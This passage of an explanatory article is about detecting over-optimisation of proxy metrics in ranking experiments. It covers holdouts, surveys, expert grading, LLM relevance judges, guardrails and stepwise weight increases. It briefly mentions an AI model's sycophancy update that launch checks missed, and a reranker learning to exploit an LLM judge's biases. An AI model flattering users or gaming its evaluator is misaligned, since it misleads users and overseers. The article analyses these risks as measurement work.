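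Sometimes the right decision is to reject every candidate proxy. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on Meta's tool for checking proxies, reports on six applications. Four produced a usable proxy, in some cases after a correction, and together these support about 7,500 experiments a year. In the other two, the tool rejected all the candidates, which stopped Meta from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

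If an experiment is large enough to measure the goal fairly well, a team can use both the proxy and the goal metric. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes basing the decision on a weighted mix of them. The proxy gets more weight if, in past experiments, the true effects on it closely followed the true effects on the goal.

### A high correlation at Mercari

An engagement metric can correlate strongly with the goal across experiments and still be a poor basis for launch decisions. Mercari's three rerankers raised the tap rate by 5.1%, 9.2% and 17.6%, while transactions per user changed by −12.6%, −18.6% and +19.2%. The correlation between the two sets of changes is about 0.89, but launching every reranker that raised the tap rate would have included two that reduced transactions per user.

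Correlation measures whether larger changes in one metric go with larger changes in the other, but not whether the two changes have the same sign. A straight line fitted to Mercari's results predicts a rise in purchases only when taps rise by more than about 12%, and a loss below that. A team should therefore also count how often the engagement metric improved while the goal got worse.

Three data points are too few to establish a general relationship between taps and purchases. Three pairs of unrelated random numbers would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 30% of the time. Mercari had also changed its retriever before the last test, so even the 12% threshold may reflect that change. The example shows only that two wrong launches can occur despite a high correlation.

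### Long-running holdout groups

The most direct check is to measure the goal itself for longer. In a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users keeps the old ranking for months while everyone else gets the new versions. This can reveal slow reversals such as the one in YouTube's watch time.

A holdout also measures the combined effect of many launches. If each of 50 launches lowers retention by 0.1%, no single test is likely to detect the loss, but the holdout group will end up with about 5% higher retention than everyone else.

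The main cost is the number of users it needs. A common rule for the size of each group is:

users per group = 16 × variance / (difference to detect)²

If a new ranking raises the share of users who click from 40% to 42%, detecting the change takes about 9,600 users per group. If it also raises retention from 20% to 20.1%, detecting that takes about 2.6 million per group. Running the experiment longer may not reduce the number of users needed. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics didn't shrink as experiments continued. Engineers must also keep the old system running for the holdout group, whose users miss any real improvements.

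Before relying on small differences, a team can run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. With the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 should show a significant difference by chance. A much higher rate points to a fault in the experiment system. Kohavi and colleagues call A/A tests their most useful tool for finding such faults and recommend running them continuously.

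### Surveys

Surveys can measure satisfaction that logs don't record, as the survey in the Twitter audit did for political tweets. In the AI Overviews experiment, users' experience did not improve even though far more searches ended without a click.

Surveys need fewer users than retention tests but can still require many. If 70% of users are satisfied, detecting a change of 2 percentage points takes about 8,400 answers per group. At a 2% response rate, the company would have to ask 420,000 people in each group. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, and the new ranking may affect who answers, for instance by driving away the least satisfied users before they see the question.

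A survey also can't detect errors that users don't notice. The customer who wrongly believes the return window is 60 days will report being satisfied, at least until the shop refuses to take back the laptop.

### Expert-graded samples

Experts can catch the 60-day answer because they can check it against the policy. Expert grades also revealed the weakness of the rerankers trained on Baidu's clicks.

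A useful sample can be much smaller than Baidu's, which covered about 7,000 queries. Li and colleagues judged 400 queries from American phones, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. To compare two rankings, a team can save effort by having experts grade only the queries whose top results differ, without telling them which ranking is new. If the experts prefer the new ranking for 230 of 400 such queries, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

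The sample that experts grade has to come from the results that the new reranker promotes. Grades collected under the old ranking may cover few of the pages that the new one overrates, which is where over-optimisation harms the results. Experts therefore have to grade new results for each important launch.

### Language models as relevance judges

A language model can grade far more results than experts can, and unlike clicks, its grades don't depend on a page's position in the live results. In Yu and colleagues' test on Baidu data, a ranker trained on such grades matched human grades more closely than one trained on clicks, except on frequent queries.

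That comparison measures agreement between finished rankings and human grades. Before using a judge for evaluation, a team should also compare its individual grades with those of experts, and simple percentages can mislead here. Suppose experts find 10 of 100 pages relevant. A judge that calls every page irrelevant agrees with them 90% of the time but is useless. Another judge marks 15 pages as relevant, including 7 of the experts' 10, and agrees 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

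kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The useless judge gets a kappa of 0. The other judge would reach 78% agreement by chance, so its kappa is (0.89 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.5. The natural comparison is with the kappa between two experts, since people also disagree about relevance.

Good agreement on ordinary pages doesn't make the judge safe to optimise. If it slightly overrates pages that repeat the user's question, a reranker trained on its grades will learn to promote such pages, and the judge will then grade the new ranking as better. The judge has become a new proxy, and using it for both training and evaluation hides the error, just as using clicks for both does. A second language model is only a partial safeguard because it may make the same mistakes as the first, just as rerankers in an ensemble may share mistakes when trained on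 the same clicks.

Human grades kept out of the reranker's training can show how much of a measured gain is real. Suppose an automated judge gives the old ranking an average score of 0.75 and the new one 0.80. Experts grade a random sample from each and find that the judge scored the old ranking 0.02 too high on average and the new one 0.06 too high. The corrected averages are 0.73 and 0.74, so most of the apparent gain comes from the judge's errors. A team that measured the judge's error only on the old ranking would have missed this.

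Judges can also miss improvements that users would notice, as they did in the revision tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Replacing clicks and complaints entirely with a judge would lose some evidence that only users can provide.

### Limits on secondary metrics

Many teams set limits, often called guardrails, on other metrics that a launch must not harm. *UGR* (2026) describes a test of a recommendation ranker at Taobao that ran for more than 14 days. With the new ranker, 1.32% more users clicked and transactions rose by 3.29%. One advertising measure changed by +0.08% and another by −0.93%, both within the company's limits. Response time rose by 12 milliseconds.

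These limits protected Taobao's advertising business and service speed, but they would not have detected buyers' regret. A guardrail covers only the harms somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's launch checks for the April 2025 update, for example, didn't include a test for sycophancy.

Limits can also reveal a trade-off when the main metrics agree. In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), a language-model reranker for property listings raised the click-through rate by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8% in a month-long A/B test. Visits are much closer to the goal than clicks, so the increase in visits is good evidence that the reranker helped. But the reranker made responses 4.2 seconds slower on average. A strict limit on response time would have blocked the launch, and the company would have had to decide whether the extra visits were worth the slower responses.

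Guardrails take little work to add once the metrics exist, but each added metric raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 unrelated metrics and a 5% threshold, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. A finding of "no significant harm" doesn't prove that a change is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect the harm. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, such as 0.5% of purchases, and launch only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

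### Increasing the strength in steps

All of these checks can miss over-optimisation if a team tests only one setting. The team can instead increase the weight on engagement in steps and measure the goal independently at each step. The help page could keep its current ranking for a control group and show three other groups rankings in which predicted clicks make up 10%, 20% and 40% of the score. If solved problems rise at 10%, level off at 20% and fall at 40%, the team can stop increasing the weight early, at a setting close to the best. If they fall even at 10%, a smaller weight may not help, and the team should look for a different signal.

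Mercari's first two rounds come closest to such a test on a live reranker. From the first round to the second, the gain in taps grew, and so did the loss of transactions. Mercari hadn't planned the rounds as a series of steps, and they also differed in their inputs. Still, a team that tracked transactions at each step would have had a warning in the first round, before it worked on predicting taps more accurately.

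Each setting needs a group of users large enough to measure the goal, so testing more settings requires more users. Teams can reduce the number needed by having experts grade many settings offline, then testing only two or three on live users. Live tests are still necessary because offline grades can't show how people will respond to the new ranking or whether they will come back.
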